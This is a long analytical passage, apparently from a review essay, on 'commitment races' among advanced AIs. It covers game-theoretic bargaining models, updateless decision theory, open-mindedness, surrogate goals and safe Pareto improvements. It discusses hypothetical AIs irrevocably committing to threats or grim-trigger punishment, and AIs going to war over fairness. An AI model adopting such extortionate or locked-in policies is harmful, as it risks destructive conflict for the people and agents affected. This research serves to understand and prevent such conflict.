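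*Disagreement and Authority* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2007) had reported a similar result for commitments that never fail. Its model has two equilibria in which one side takes the whole surplus, and one in which both sides behave alike and usually fail to agree. In a simplified version, committing costs 1% of the pie, uncommitted bargainers split it equally, and the only choices are to wait or to demand everything. When both behave alike, each commits 98% of the time, they clash in about 96% of cases, and each expects only 1% of the pie. Ellingsen and Miettinen concluded that the only workable alternative to costly conflict was a very unequal relationship in which one side had authority over the other.

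These results depend heavily on how commitments work. Dutta found much less disagreement when the penalty for backing down could be anything from nothing to more than the whole pie, and both players could observe the penalties almost exactly before deciding whether to back down. A greedy demand then makes the other player less willing to back down. A player who would lose 20% of the pie by backing down will do so if he is offered 40%, but not if he is offered 10%. Disagreement disappears altogether if both players face the same uncertain penalty, or if their penalties are independent and high ones are likely enough.

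Dutta's examples come from politics. In one, the Indian government and the activist Anna Hazare made incompatible demands over an anti-corruption bill before it was clear which side the public would take. Hazare drew enormous crowds, so he would have lost more by retreating than the government would, and the government gave way. An AI that had irrevocably rewritten its code would be closer to the all-or-nothing version of the model, because no offer could make backing down worthwhile for it.

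How long a commitment lasts also matters. In *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* (Miettinen and Perea, 2015), two players take turns making offers. Before each round, both can commit to a minimum share, but the commitments lapse if the round fails, as when a negotiating team goes home for new instructions. The players agree immediately, and the player who offers first does slightly worse than the other. She gains nothing by committing, because she sees the other player's commitment before she makes her offer. He knows this, so he commits to the largest share she would give him rather than wait for another round.

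A player who will be able to see the other's commitment and adjust to it can therefore lose by committing, even when she moves first in the bargaining itself. Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, tested a similar game in which pairs divided €12. If they failed to agree, the proposer got €2 and the responder got nothing. A selfish responder who can commit should demand €10, and the proposer should wait. But responders committed to roughly half, and so did proposers when they could commit too. By the later rounds these pairs wasted almost no money, while pairs playing without commitments still lost a significant amount.

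That outcome is compatible with the theory. Chlaß and Miettinen cite proofs that if commitments are free, permanent and certain to succeed, any equilibrium of the original game is still an equilibrium outcome when players can commit. Two agents who both commit to exactly half have no reason to do anything else. But they could also settle on many other divisions, so each has to know which one the other has in mind. The students probably had little doubt about how to divide €12 fairly, whereas Kokotajlo's two AIs had picked different formulas.

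When more than two agents bargain, whether commitment can lead to waste depends on whether everyone has to agree. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* covers groups whose members can declare that they will reject any share below some minimum, where each declaration binds with a fixed probability. Under unanimity, there is always a wasteful equilibrium, and efficient ones exist only if the group is small enough and declarations are likely enough to bind. Under any majority rule, every equilibrium is efficient. A plausible reason is that a majority can leave out a member who asks for too much, which isn't possible when there are only two agents.

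### Who goes first, and what it is worth

The bargaining models fix when the players commit. In 1990, the economists Jonathan Hamilton and Steven Slutsky let the players choose when to commit, in a model of two firms deciding how much to sell. A small example shows the difference between their two versions. The goods cost nothing to make, and the price in dollars is 12 minus the total number of units sold. If the firms choose at the same time, each sells 4 units and earns $16. If one goes first and the other can see its choice, the leader sells 6 and earns $18, while the follower sells 3 and earns $9. If both sell 6 in the hope of leading, the price falls to zero and neither earns anything.

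In one version, the firms first announce whether they will choose early or late, and then choose their quantities in that order. Each does better by going early, whatever the other does. Both therefore go early, choose at the same time, and earn $16 each, as they would have without any choice of timing. This race is harmless because, before deciding how much to sell, each firm knows that the other is also going early.

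In the other version, a firm that moves early must fix its quantity without knowing whether its competitor is doing the same. In the example, selling 6 early is better than waiting only if the chance that the other firm will also sell 6 early is below 2/11, or about 18%. Hamilton and Slutsky found equilibria in which either firm leads, and one in which both move early and sell the moderate amount. They expected one firm to emerge as leader, because a firm that is at all unsure what the other will do does better to wait than to fix a moderate quantity early.

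Neither prediction did very well in the laboratory. In the announcement game, *Endogenous timing in duopoly* (Fonseca, Müller and Normann, 2005) found that a substantial proportion of people chose to go late. In the game with fixed quantities, *To commit or not to commit* (Huck, Müller and Normann, 1999) found that a leader and a follower hardly ever emerged, and that people often ended up at the moderate quantities instead. *Endogenous Timing in Two-Player Games* (Amir, 1995) also showed a limit of the theory, giving a counterexample to the claim that the order of moves can be predicted just from how each player's best response rises or falls with the other's action. Each player's payoff must also consistently rise or fall with the other's action.

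Going first is worth more in some games than in others, and Letchford, Korzhyk and Conitzer (2014) set out to measure the benefit in *On the value of commitment*. They distinguish committing to a single action from committing to a random choice between several. In the threat game, a threatener who commits to punishing a refusal 21% of the time will get 20 from a consequentialist target, the same as one who commits to punishing every refusal. If the target refuses anyway, the threatener loses about 2 on average instead of 10, and the target loses 21 instead of 100. Two agents that used such random commitments would do each other less harm when they misjudged each other.

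Commitment also loses its value if the follower doesn't observe it. According to *The Fragility of Commitment*, in many standard games, even a small cost of observing the leader's move gives both players the same payoffs as if the move were invisible. A follower who is already sure what the leader will do has no reason to pay to check, so the leader can't influence the follower by committing. The advantage returns if the players reason somewhat unreliably, perhaps because the follower then has something to learn by looking.

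*Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) considers commitments closer to those that worry Kokotajlo. An agent publishes a program that nobody can revoke, such as a smart contract, and the program can respond to what other agents' programs contain. One example is a stark version of the threat game, in which one player commits to nuclear annihilation unless a second player gives him a coin, and the second player hands it over.

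A game is called "Stackelberg resilient" if commitments of this kind leave its equilibria unchanged, whatever order the players make them in. An algorithm can check this quickly for games with two players who can see all earlier moves, but in general the problem is computationally intractable. So the designer of a complicated market may be unable to tell whether someone could take it over by committing first.

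Two contracts designed for the same purpose can differ in this respect. Landis and Schwartzbach examined two escrow systems, which hold a buyer's payment until the seller delivers. In one, the seller can commit to withholding the goods unless the buyer commits to disputing a delivery he has received. If the goods are worth $100 to the buyer, the price is $60 and the deposit is $20, the buyer would normally gain $40. Filing the false dispute loses him his deposit and reduces his gain to $20, which is still better than no sale, so he complies. The seller gains nothing, and the result relies on an assumption that agents will hurt each other when they lose nothing by it. The other system sends disputes to an outside judge who sometimes makes mistakes. A false dispute could then cost the seller money, so he no longer has a reason to demand one.

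A third party can sometimes rescue the victim by committing to spoil the threat. In Landis and Schwartzbach's example, this works only if the third party commits before the threatener does, so it too has a reason to hurry. But they assume that players commit one after another in a known order, which rules out collisions between agents who each thought they were first. Their results concern how much the winner of a race can take, and the harm from a race that both sides think they have won would be additional.

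### Would capable agents really do this?

Kokotajlo expected readers to object that no intelligent agent would make such a stupid commitment, since even they could foresee the bad outcome and think of a better commitment. He replied that an agent under pressure to commit early may not yet be as wise as his readers, at least in the ways that matter. Even an AI wiser than us might make mistakes nobody has anticipated.

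When he first learned about updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on, and he was later glad that he hadn't been able to bind himself to anything. A friend of his, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her sweets. He asks readers to imagine how badly that could have gone if she had been able to make any commitment credible.

The calculation for Chicken strengthens his reply, because an agent doesn't have to be stupid to lock. Locking is the right choice for any agent that puts the chance of the other locking below 2.9%, and misleading evidence could lead a careful agent to such an estimate. But an agent that can bind itself gives up more by doing so than a person who swears an oath and can still break it. This is a reason for more caution, which might delay some commitments long enough to prevent a clash. Kokotajlo regards it as one side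 of a balance that every agent has to strike. He doesn't say how that balance will usually come out, and I don't think the argument settles it.

Another objection is that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people today, so we might expect the same of AGI. Besides his doubts about reputation, Kokotajlo replies that people are bad at committing themselves. He mentions that even a fictional character, Inigo Montoya in *The Princess Bride*, couldn't simply decide to devote his life to revenge, and did so only because his father was murdered. A program might need only a change to its code to adopt a policy such as "grim trigger", which punishes a single offence forever. Kokotajlo also thinks that programs could make their commitments credible more easily than people can. He adds that brutal threats and costly fights do occur among people, particularly where there is no government,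 and that we should want AGI to be less prone to them than we are.

The reply about code is convincing for agents that can edit themselves and prove it. It is much weaker for a neural network, whose commitments other agents would find hard to check. But an agent that can't prove its commitments may still make them, and it then runs the full risk of a clash without deterring anyone.

The third objection is that an AGI foolish enough to accept "commit now, before the others do" would also accept many other arguments for doing something drastic before it is too late, and would be too incompetent to hurt anyone. Kokotajlo hopes this is true but doesn't want to count on it. He suggests looking for other arguments of the same form that might mislead an AI. This objection seems to me the weakest of the three, because committing first does work against an opponent who gives way, so an agent could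 be right to accept the argument and still misjudge a particular opponent.

### When many agents resist

Kokotajlo has since become more hopeful, partly because bullying no longer benefits the bully once enough agents resist it. As with the chance rule, how many are enough depends on how bad a fight would be for the bully. In Chicken, about 3% of drivers would have to resist, but in the threat game, more than two thirds of targets would.

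He also thinks there may be more resisters than his original argument suggests. An agent that understands commitment races has a reason to stop being a consequentialist, and he doubts that realistic agents start out as consequentialists unless somebody deliberately builds them that way. Evolution, culture or training will probably have given them some defences against exploitation. He still regarded the problem as one of his top priorities because he wasn't confident that these advantages would be enough.

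Resistance is a good answer to bullies, but it doesn't prevent the war in his own example, where both AIs were resisters.

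## Committing before thinking

A driver throws out his steering wheel at a particular moment, and the other driver either sees it before he decides or doesn't. Two programs that can predict each other's behaviour don't need such a moment. If program A swerves because it predicts that B will go straight, B's commitment has succeeded, even if the programs never exchange a message and B doesn't run until the next day. Kokotajlo argues that an agent comes second if it learns of the other's commitment, by any means, before settling on its own.

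Soto points out that besides watching the other driver, an agent learns about its opponent by simulating it roughly, or just by thinking about what the payoffs would lead anyone to do. Suppose A plans to find out what B will do and to go straight only if B swerves. This prevents a crash, but it makes A's action depend on B's, so if B can predict the plan, B can choose for both of them and will go straight.

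### Logical time

*In Logical Time, All Games are Iterated Games* (Abram Demski, 2018) uses "logical time" to mean the order in which conclusions depend on each other. Demski's example is a chess player who considers moving her bishop, plays out the game in her head, loses it in several moves, and leaves the bishop alone. The imagined game never took place, but it comes earlier in logical time than her real move because that move depends on how the imagined game went. Demski offers the idea as an aid to intuition and isn't interested in defining it formally.

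An agent that predicts something comes after it in logical time, so two agents that try to predict each other are competing to be later. Being later helps Gibbard's ampeh-playing robots, each of which wins if it can predict the other. In Chicken, being earlier is better because the other driver's choice then depends on yours.

Demski also gives a toy model in which a program proves every theorem in order of proof length, shortest first, and each theorem's place in that order is its logical time. A decision that needs only short proofs then comes before one that needs long proofs. In a game where it is better to be earlier, the agent that has thought less can have the advantage.

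Demski's title refers to a more hopeful possibility. An agent can study smaller versions of the game it is playing, including the same game between players who have had less time to think. This gives a single game something like a history, so agents could use strategies meant for repeated play. In a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma, they could cooperate by playing tit-for-tat, which means copying the other player's last move. But Demski notes that an agent could also use this history to bully. It could check whether going straight in Chicken teaches the other player to swerve and, if so, keep going straight. Repeated games have a great many possible outcomes, and he sees no easy way to rule out the very bad ones.

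### Many commitments at once

Wei Dai has worked on updateless decision theory (UDT) since 2009. Under most decision theories, an agent revises its beliefs when it observes something, then chooses the best action according to the new beliefs. An agent that follows UDT instead chooses a policy, which assigns an action to every situation the agent might face. It follows the policy with the highest expected value according to its starting beliefs, or prior.

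*Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) applies this to a version of Chicken. One driver, the predictor, foresees exactly how the other, Alice, would respond to anything he does. He moves first, and she sees his move before making her own. She gets 0 if she goes straight and he swerves, −1 if he goes straight and she swerves, and −10 if they crash.

If Alice decides only after seeing his move, she will swerve when he goes straight, because −1 is better than −10. He foresees this and goes straight. If her policy is to go straight whatever he does, he foresees that too, so he swerves and she gets 0. An updateless Alice therefore adopts this policy and gets the same benefit as if she had thrown out her steering wheel.

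Her policy fixes her response to both of his possible moves. An agent that might learn the answers to twenty yes-or-no questions before acting has to fix its response to more than a million combinations of answers. If it applies UDT to everything it will ever do, it also fixes its responses to threats, offers and opponents it hasn't met. So an agent that becomes updateless makes all these commitments at once, based on what it believes at the time. Kokotajlo thinks consequentialists have a strong incentive to become updateless as soon as they can.

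Suppose both drivers are updateless and can reason about each other. To choose a policy, A needs to know how B would respond to each one. But if A studies B closely, it may discover that B will go straight regardless, in which case A's best policy is to swerve. A therefore has a reason to stop studying B and choose based on a rough impression, and B has the same reason to stop studying A. If each has the impression that the other will probably swerve, both go straight. According to Demski, such an agent wants to set the rules before anyone else can, but also wants to know how everyone else will react to them. He concludes that two such agents would race to make the less informed decision.

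One commenter on Soto's post objected that neither agent can decide first, since each is only discovering what its decision was always going to be. Soto agrees that the decisions are fixed in advance, but the agents don't know them while they are still reasoning, so whether they race depends on what they believe about each other. An agent has no reason to race if it thinks its opponent's action is independent of its own, but it does if it thinks its own stubbornness makes the opponent more likely to yield, perhaps because the opponent is simulating it.

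### What learning costs

In the original game of Chicken, a driver gets 5 for going straight when the other swerves and −100 for a crash. The table uses these payoffs to show when it helps to know what the other driver will do, giving A's expected payoff from its best choice in each case.

| | A finds out what B will do | A decides without finding out |
|---|---|---|
| **B ignores A and swerves half the time** | 2 | −0.5 |
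| **B predicts A and adapts** | −1 | 5 |

If B ignores A, learning B's move raises A's payoff by 2.5, because A can then go straight when it is safe and swerve when it isn't. But if B predicts A, learning B's move lowers A's payoff by 6, because B will go straight against a driver who adapts and swerve for one committed to going straight. A may not know which kind of opponent it faces, and trying to find out could make A's choice depend on B's.

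Soto calls this a fundamental trade-off between the benefits of learning and the strategic benefits of not letting your actions depend on what you learn. It applies to learning mathematical facts as well as to learning about other agents. The predictor in a counterfactual mugging could use a distant digit of pi instead of a coin, asking for $100 if the digit is even and paying $1,000 if it is odd. An agent that hasn't worked out the digit wants to be one that pays. If it works out that the digit is even, and acts on that, it will refuse. But knowing the digit might be useful for other things, and the same is true of almost any fact.

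Soto argues that an agent can't avoid the problem by learning everything and then choosing which facts to use, because the same problem arises for the procedure it uses to choose. If the procedure takes all the facts into account, the agent's action still depends on all of them, and an opponent can exploit this. If the procedure ignores some of the facts, the agent decided to ignore them before it knew what they were, which is what an updateless agent does.

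An agent could make exceptions if it knew exactly when it would need a fact. Soto imagines someone who expects to need the digit of pi only if a quiz-show host asks for it, so she can plan to compute it then, give her answer and forget it. But agents rarely know in advance which situations they will face or what a piece of information will be useful for.

Drivers might also protect themselves by refusing to look. One commenter on Kokotajlo's post suggested that a driver in Chicken wear a blindfold. If both drivers do, neither gains by throwing out his steering wheel, since the other won't see it. Kokotajlo replied that they could still crash if each wrongly expected the other to be watching. Refusing to simulate an opponent also doesn't stop the opponent from simulating you. By refusing, you commit to acting on your starting beliefs, in the hope that the opponent will notice and adapt.

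### Whether an updateless agent needs to avoid information

Yudkowsky denies that updateless agents are afraid to learn. He says such an agent responds to new information as its past self would have wanted, so learning something can't make it act against its earlier plans. He allows one exception, for an opponent who punishes the agent specifically for having learned something, but he thinks that opponent would lose by doing so.

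This is correct for observations that arrive after the agent has chosen its policy. An updateless Alice can safely watch the predictor because she has already decided how to respond to each move. Soto accepts this and says he exaggerated in describing such agents as scared of information. He means that they face a trade-off between letting a future action depend on some piece of information and not letting it.

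The agent still has to decide this from its starting beliefs, before it knows what the information would show. Soto says no rule gives the right answer whatever those beliefs are. One updateless agent may expect its opponents to give way to stubbornness and another may expect them never to yield, so the two will choose different policies. If two agents each expect the other to give way, they will crash, even though neither avoided any information or departed from UDT.

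Yudkowsky's account also leaves open how long the agent should think before choosing its policy. A real agent can't see all the consequences of its beliefs at once, as an ideal reasoner would. It has to work them out, and while doing so it may discover what its opponent has committed to.

Another commenter on Kokotajlo's post proposed that an agent needn't commit early. When someone threatens it, it can ask what it would have committed to if it had considered the situation beforehand with its present intelligence, and then do that. Kokotajlo objected that an agent's intelligence includes much of what it has learned. If the imagined earlier self knows that this threat is likely, it will plan to give in, and the agent will be as exploitable as before. If the earlier self knows too little, it will make commitments that look foolish in retrospect. Kokotajlo knew of several ways to decide how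 much the earlier self should know, and recalled that each failed in one of these two ways.

### Would capable agents converge?

Wei Dai thinks the problem of commitment races may not have a clean solution. Agents may each try to win by making the best commitments they can as quickly as they can, or they may mix racing and trading in some messy way. He warns against concluding that people know in theory how an agent should behave and only need to get an AI to do it.

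Kokotajlo agrees that there may be no simple rule of the usual kind that does well among many different agents who can learn about each other and rewrite themselves. He suspects that a wise person with good tools might do better than any such rule. If so, there is less reason to expect agents to converge. Separate reasoners can arrive at the same short formula, but a large collection of judgements and habits is much more likely to vary with an agent's history.

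Yudkowsky expects capable agents to avoid the race. He distrusts any argument which implies that the weaker reasoner should win, as the argument from logical time seems to in Chicken. He denies that very intelligent agents would compete to be one level more sophisticated than each other, with the winner taking $9 of the $10 in the Ultimatum game. He thinks they would play in a way that gives nobody a reason to compete like this, and would refuse to reward anyone who did.

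Soto thinks some agents might play like this, but asks why most would. The rule that nobody should profit by outwitting the other side is also an idea of fairness, though more abstract than an even split. A newly built superintelligence might instead believe that most others are simulating it and will adapt to whatever it does. Stubbornness would then look best to it, and it may commit before it learns otherwise.

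Soto's comparison with playing Go against your own copy also applies to what agents know. Someone who understands more game theory can handle harder situations, but opponents who understand more are also harder to anticipate. Soto therefore expects a mature superintelligence to be in much the same position as a new one, with a few commitments that are clearly good, a few that are clearly bad and many that it can't judge without the risk of thinking too much. He thinks there is a less than 50% chance that most superintelligences will converge on one well-defined and high degree of updatelessness, and bargain easily as a result. This estimate is his impression, not the result of a model. He also thinks that superintelligences might find reliable signs of which topics are safe to think about and have no trouble coordinating.

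Agents that reason alike have another way to avoid the race. A commenter on Kokotajlo's post pointed to a remark from 2009 that an agent can't decide to think less than its opponents if its decision is correlated with theirs. Suppose two copies of the same program play the lock-or-wait version of Chicken, and each knows that the other will choose whatever it chooses. Each gets −100 if they lock and 2 if they wait, so both wait. This reason to wait becomes weaker the more the programs differ, and Kokotajlo's two AIs differed enough to adopt different formulas for fairness. The commenter also thought it would be very awkward to rely on this kind of reasoning when deciding how long to let an AI think before it commits.

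Selection might favour agents that adapt over agents that don't, even if reasoning favours neither. Soto compares updateless agents to gamblers who maximise their expected wealth. Suppose a gambler can repeatedly bet at even odds with a 60% chance of winning. He maximises his expected wealth by staking everything each time, but then he has only about a 0.6% chance of having any money left after ten bets. A gambler who stakes a fifth of his money each time will probably do well. Similarly, an agent that stakes everything on its opponents giving way may do very well a few times and then be destroyed, while agents that adapt survive.

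But agents that adapt may also lose most of their resources to those that don't. In the lock-or-wait game, drivers who lock do better than drivers who wait as long as they make up less than about 2.9% of the population, and worse above that. Selection over many encounters would therefore keep a small share of drivers who lock. Selection would have less effect if a handful of AIs met only once. Soto considers the outcome unclear for AI training and for conflicts on Earth or between distant civilisations. He thinks a superintelligence's decision theory may depend largely on how people happened to train it.

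In a later comment, he argued that training is unlikely to produce a completely updateless agent, because real agents rely on many separate heuristics instead of computing one policy for everything. But an AI that learned its habits from people might not handle threats any better than they do. One participant in the discussion of Kokotajlo's post thought that people handle threats badly, and that an AI that deferred to them would too.

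### Revising the starting beliefs

An agent that commits early may not have thought of some possibilities at all, which is worse than being uncertain about them. Macé and colleagues compare this to playing a board game without knowing that one of the rules exists. They worry that a race could push an early AGI to fix its policy before it has thought of, for example, some attitude to fairness that its bargaining partners might have.

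Suppose Alice has adopted the policy of always going straight in her game of Chicken with the predictor. It hasn't occurred to her that he might be crazy, meaning that he goes straight whatever her policy is. She thinks of this possibility only after he goes straight.

A closed-minded agent, as Macé and colleagues use the term, keeps its old policy. This is fine against a normal predictor, who would have swerved, but it loses Alice 10 against a crazy one. An open-minded agent asks what probability it should have assigned to the new possibility at the outset, had it thought of it, and follows the policy that would have been best given that probability. If Alice settles on a probability *c* that the predictor is crazy, always going straight is worth −10*c* to her. Swerving whenever he goes straight is worth −1, since a normal predictor will foresee it and go straight, just as a crazy one would.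 So she should choose the swerving policy if *c* is above one in ten.

Alice revises her starting beliefs to include something they left out, but she remains updateless about what she has seen him do. With ordinary updating, she would instead reason that because he went straight, he is probably crazy.

But a normal predictor can take advantage of her open-mindedness. He foresees that if he goes straight, she will think of the crazy type and swerve, so he goes straight, and she gets −1 instead of 0. Macé and colleagues show that an agent in this position can't always follow the policy that looks best from its revised beliefs and also be safe from opponents who exploit its new ideas. They would rather accept some exploitation than have the agent keep following a policy it now considers a mistake.

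How much this hurts Alice depends on how she chooses the new probability. If she has no better method than treating both types as equally likely, she will swerve and lose 1 per encounter. A stubborn driver would lose only 0.5 on average if 5% of drivers are really crazy. Opponents could therefore gain by making her think of frightening but rare possibilities.

Macé and colleagues also ask when an open-minded agent would want to make itself closed-minded. It might want to save computation, to avoid coming to hold beliefs that it doesn't now endorse, or to be treated better by others, who might, for instance, find a closed-minded policy easier to predict. The last reason is likely to apply in a commitment race, so an open-minded agent may still feel pressure to bind itself early.

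Demski defends open-mindedness for a different reason in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024), arguing that UDT can prevent an agent from learning. In his example, the predictor from the counterfactual mugging comes back every week to ask for $100 over the same coin toss. If the coin had landed the other way, the predictor would have paid the agent $10,000 a week. An agent that follows UDT keeps paying for as long as the predictor returns, for the sake of a world it has known for years not to exist.

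Agents need to start with a prior that covers many possible worlds if they are to learn which one they live in, and Demski thinks this makes the problem much worse. Suppose an agent started out thinking there was a 50% chance that it lived in a world of lizards who reward anyone whose policy is to update in the ordinary way. It now knows that it lives on Earth, but UDT may still require it to act as the lizards would have liked. A broad enough prior will also include imaginary opponents who punish or reward almost any bargaining policy, so an updateless agent could give in to threats from agents it knows don't exist.

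Demski considers a remedy in which the agent applies UDT to the beliefs it held some time ago and keeps moving that date forward. The agent would eventually accept any given fact, but slowly enough to keep the benefits of updatelessness in the meantime. He doesn't claim that rationality requires this.

Slow learning would protect an agent from brief threats better than from persistent ones. Suppose the threat game is played every week, and the threatener loses 10 each time the target refuses and gains 20 each time it pays. If the target refuses for 50 weeks, then decides the threatener will never stop and starts paying, the threatener will have lost 500 and will recover it in another 25 weeks. A patient threatener who knew how fast the target learned could plan on this.

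A defender of UDT would say that it departs from the locally best action only when the agent's starting beliefs give it a good reason to. Demski answers that the reason is only as good as those beliefs. If designers had narrowed humanity's real starting beliefs down to two candidates, they would want their AI to find out which was correct rather than compromise between them forever. He thinks people are in a similar position, since they are still working out what their starting beliefs should be.

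He also suggests treating the agent's hypotheses as parties to a bargain. A hypothesis might agree to give up $100 once so that another gains $10,000, without agreeing to do so every week, and the others needn't concede much to a greedy one such as the lizard world. He listed finding a workable version as an open problem, and in November 2025 he published a further post, *Geometric UDT*. *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, a reference page he edited in May 2026, describes the general aim as allowing some changes in probabilities without fully updating on evidence.

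Soto sees open-mindedness as a way to find out which partial commitments look good given what people now know about game theory, and he doesn't think it removes the trade-off. A commenter defended open-mindedness by arguing that if an agent has a specific reason to expect others to punish it for being open-minded, stopping can be the right choice under the theory itself. Without such a reason, the commenter argued, it would be arbitrary to assume that staying open-minded will do more harm than good.

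### Choosing what to put off

Another proposal from the discussion of Soto's post is that an agent should be updateless about observations but update on anything it can work out by reasoning. Such an agent would never have a motive to avoid thinking clearly. It would still pay in a counterfactual mugging based on a coin, but not in one based on a digit of pi, a loss the commenter who made the proposal was willing to accept.

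Soto doubts there is a sharp line between what an agent observes and what it computes. He is more worried that other agents might not adopt the same rule. If an agent following the rule can work out by reasoning alone that an opponent will commit to going straight, it will treat that as settled and swerve. The proposal would therefore prevent some crashes but reward opponents whose stubbornness is easy to deduce.

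Soto pictures a realistic agent as a small, slow reasoner that recommends policies to a larger, faster one. The large reasoner learns freely but follows the small one's policy on matters such as threats, and the small one changes its mind only occasionally. Another commenter replied that the simple reasoning is also easier for other agents to follow. If you want them to take your response into account, it helps to choose your policy by a method they can reproduce and apply your more detailed knowledge only afterwards. Soto's design has the same weakness as Demski's moving date, because an opponent may be able to wait until the small reasoner changes its mind.

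Kokotajlo suggests that an agent could resolve not to think in detail about what exploitative agents might have committed to until it has found a bargaining strategy with very good properties. In the meantime, it would go on learning about the world and about cooperation. This requires much less of the agent than fixing a whole policy in advance, and if most agents did it, they would know a good deal by the time they committed to anything.

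The agent has to notice the danger in time and recognise which thoughts to postpone, although even elementary game theory reveals something about how opponents are likely to behave. An AI trained on human writing would already have read a lot about threats and bargaining. Soto observes that people have learned this much without obviously losing bargaining power. This is some evidence that the early steps are safe, but he doesn't think it shows how far an agent can safely take its thinking.

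The people who train an AI can make some of these choices for it. Soto thinks that if they saw an early AGI about to make a naive commitment, they could first teach it things they were already fairly sure were safe for it to know. His example is the safe Pareto improvement, a change in how agents bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off as before.

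## Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements

Two AIs that each resist unfair demands can still go to war if they disagree about what is fair. One response is to leave their demands as they are and make the conflict less harmful. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives an example in which two parties who would otherwise fight over a territory tell their delegates to hold a lottery instead. Each side's chance of getting the territory equals the chance it would have had of winning the war. Neither side has to ask for less, and both avoid the destruction.

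The earliest version of this idea was about threats. Caspar Oesterheld proposed it in 2016, in unpublished work at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research group that studies conflict between powerful AIs. According to CLR's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Tobias Baumann published the first post about it in 2017 and coined the term "surrogate goal". Yudkowsky independently thought of something similar.

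### A goal for others to threaten

A surrogate goal is an extra goal that an agent adopts so that others will threaten it instead of what the agent really values. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann imagines an agent, Alice, who wants money but cares even more about staying alive. She changes her goals so that she also cares strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere 42.82 cm across. Someone who would have threatened to kill her unless she paid can now threaten to make the sphere instead. If she refuses and he makes it, she loses nothing she cared about before the change.

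In the threat game, suppose the threatener carries out one threat in ten because the two sides have misjudged each other, and the target gives in the rest of the time. The table shows the target's losses, measured by the target's original values.

| | Threat against what the target values | Threat against a worthless token |
|---|---|---|
| **Target pays (90%)** | target −20, threatener 20 | target −20, threatener 20 |
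| **Target refuses, threatener punishes (10%)** | target −100, threatener −10 | target 0, threatener −10 |
| **Average** | target −28, threatener 17 | target −18, threatener 17 |

A surrogate goal does nothing to stop extortion, because the target pays just as often as before. Its benefit comes entirely from the threats that fail and grows with the severity of the punishment. If the punishment took 10,000 from the target, the average loss would fall from 1,018 to 18. The rules for refusing threats offer little protection in that case.

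The target must actually come to care about the token, however, and the threatener must be able to tell that it has. If the target only pretended to care, it would never pay 20 to protect the token, and a threatener who realised this would go back to threatening what the target really values. Baumann notes that once Alice cares about the sphere, she has a reason to keep quiet about it, because nobody can use the sphere against her without knowing that she minds. It is easier to announce the change before making it, or to build an AI with the surrogate goal from the start.

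Yudkowsky argued that such a goal would be unstable. An agent that really cares about platinum spheres has the same reason to shield that goal as it had to shield its life, so it might adopt a second surrogate goal to protect the first, or delete the first so that nobody could threaten it. Baumann thinks the agent could avoid this by committing to keep its new goals, though he isn't sure how best to implement the commitment. An updateless agent could take threats against the sphere seriously without changing its goals, because that policy looked best from its starting beliefs.

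### Whether the threatener would accept the substitute

A surrogate goal shouldn't affect what the agent does when nobody is threatening it, which is why Baumann chose something as rare as a sphere of an exact size. Alternatively, the agent could care about spheres only when someone makes them to carry out a threat, but it would then need a reliable way to tell threats from trade.

The surrogate goal must also be separate from what the agent already values. If Alice's surrogate goal were to prevent murder, a threat to kill her would threaten both her surrogate goal and her original goals. Even with a separate surrogate goal, a threatener who wanted more leverage might threaten her life as well as threatening to create the sphere. Baumann therefore suggests that Alice should consider larger spheres worse, so that the threatener can raise the stakes by threatening to make a bigger one.

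The hardest condition to meet is what Baumann calls threatener-neutrality, which requires threats to be exactly as attractive after the change as before. If the threatener loses 12 instead of 10 by destroying the token, he expects 16.8 from threatening it and 17 from the original threat, so he sticks with the original. He might even punish the target for adopting the surrogate, to discourage others. If he loses only 8, he switches, but threats become profitable when the chance of payment is above about 29%, instead of 33%, so the target would attract threats that nobody would have made before.

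The target may not know how much the threatener would lose through either threat. Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals and private information*, models a threatener who has private knowledge of these losses, including damage to his reputation and the reactions of third parties. Threatening to kill people might be more likely to bring in the police than threatening to make a platinum sphere. A token that suits one threatener may therefore be impractical for another. Its suitability can also change over time, and Baumann mentions that new mining technology could make platinum spheres easy to produce.

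The target can allow for some error by making itself slightly less likely to give in to the original threat. Suppose it pays 90% of the time when someone threatens the token and 89% of the time when someone threatens what it really values. The original threat is now worth only 16.7 to the threatener, so he will threaten the token even if destroying it costs him 12. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues mention this option in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026). Its drawback, they note, is that some threateners may ignore the surrogate goal, perhaps through incompetence. Against those threateners, the target's average loss rises from 28 to 28.8.

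Neutrality is harder to achieve when several agents care about the same thing. Alice's relatives also want her to stay alive, so a threat to kill her puts pressure on the whole family. If each relative chooses a different token, a threat to make Alice's sphere puts pressure only on her, and the threatener may prefer the original threat. If they all choose the same token, some of them may be drawn into threats that would otherwise have targeted someone else. Baumann would like agents with similar goals to choose similar surrogates, but the choice of token is arbitrary and he doesn't know how they would coordinate on it. Some might also do better by deviating, for example by choosing an unusual token that few people would threaten to make.

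### Improvements that need no agreement about the default

A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. Parties often find it hard to agree on one because they disagree about what would happen otherwise. In Chicken, a driver who is sure the other will swerve expects to get 5, so he turns down a coin toss worth 2. Even if he isn't sure, he has a reason to say he is. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, point out that this can block a deal even between players who can make binding joint agreements.

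A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) avoids this disagreement because it leaves every party at least as well off whatever would otherwise have happened. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, define it for players who let representatives play a game on their behalf. By default, the representatives play the original game, Γ, as well as they can. The players could instead tell them to play an altered game, Γˢ, with fewer options or different payoffs. If Π(Γ) stands for whatever outcome the representatives reach in Γ, then Γˢ is an SPI on Γ when

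*u*(Π(Γˢ)) ≥ *u*(Π(Γ)) for every player, with certainty.

Here *u* measures the outcomes by the players' original payoffs, whatever the representatives have been told to aim for. The players don't have to estimate how likely each outcome is.

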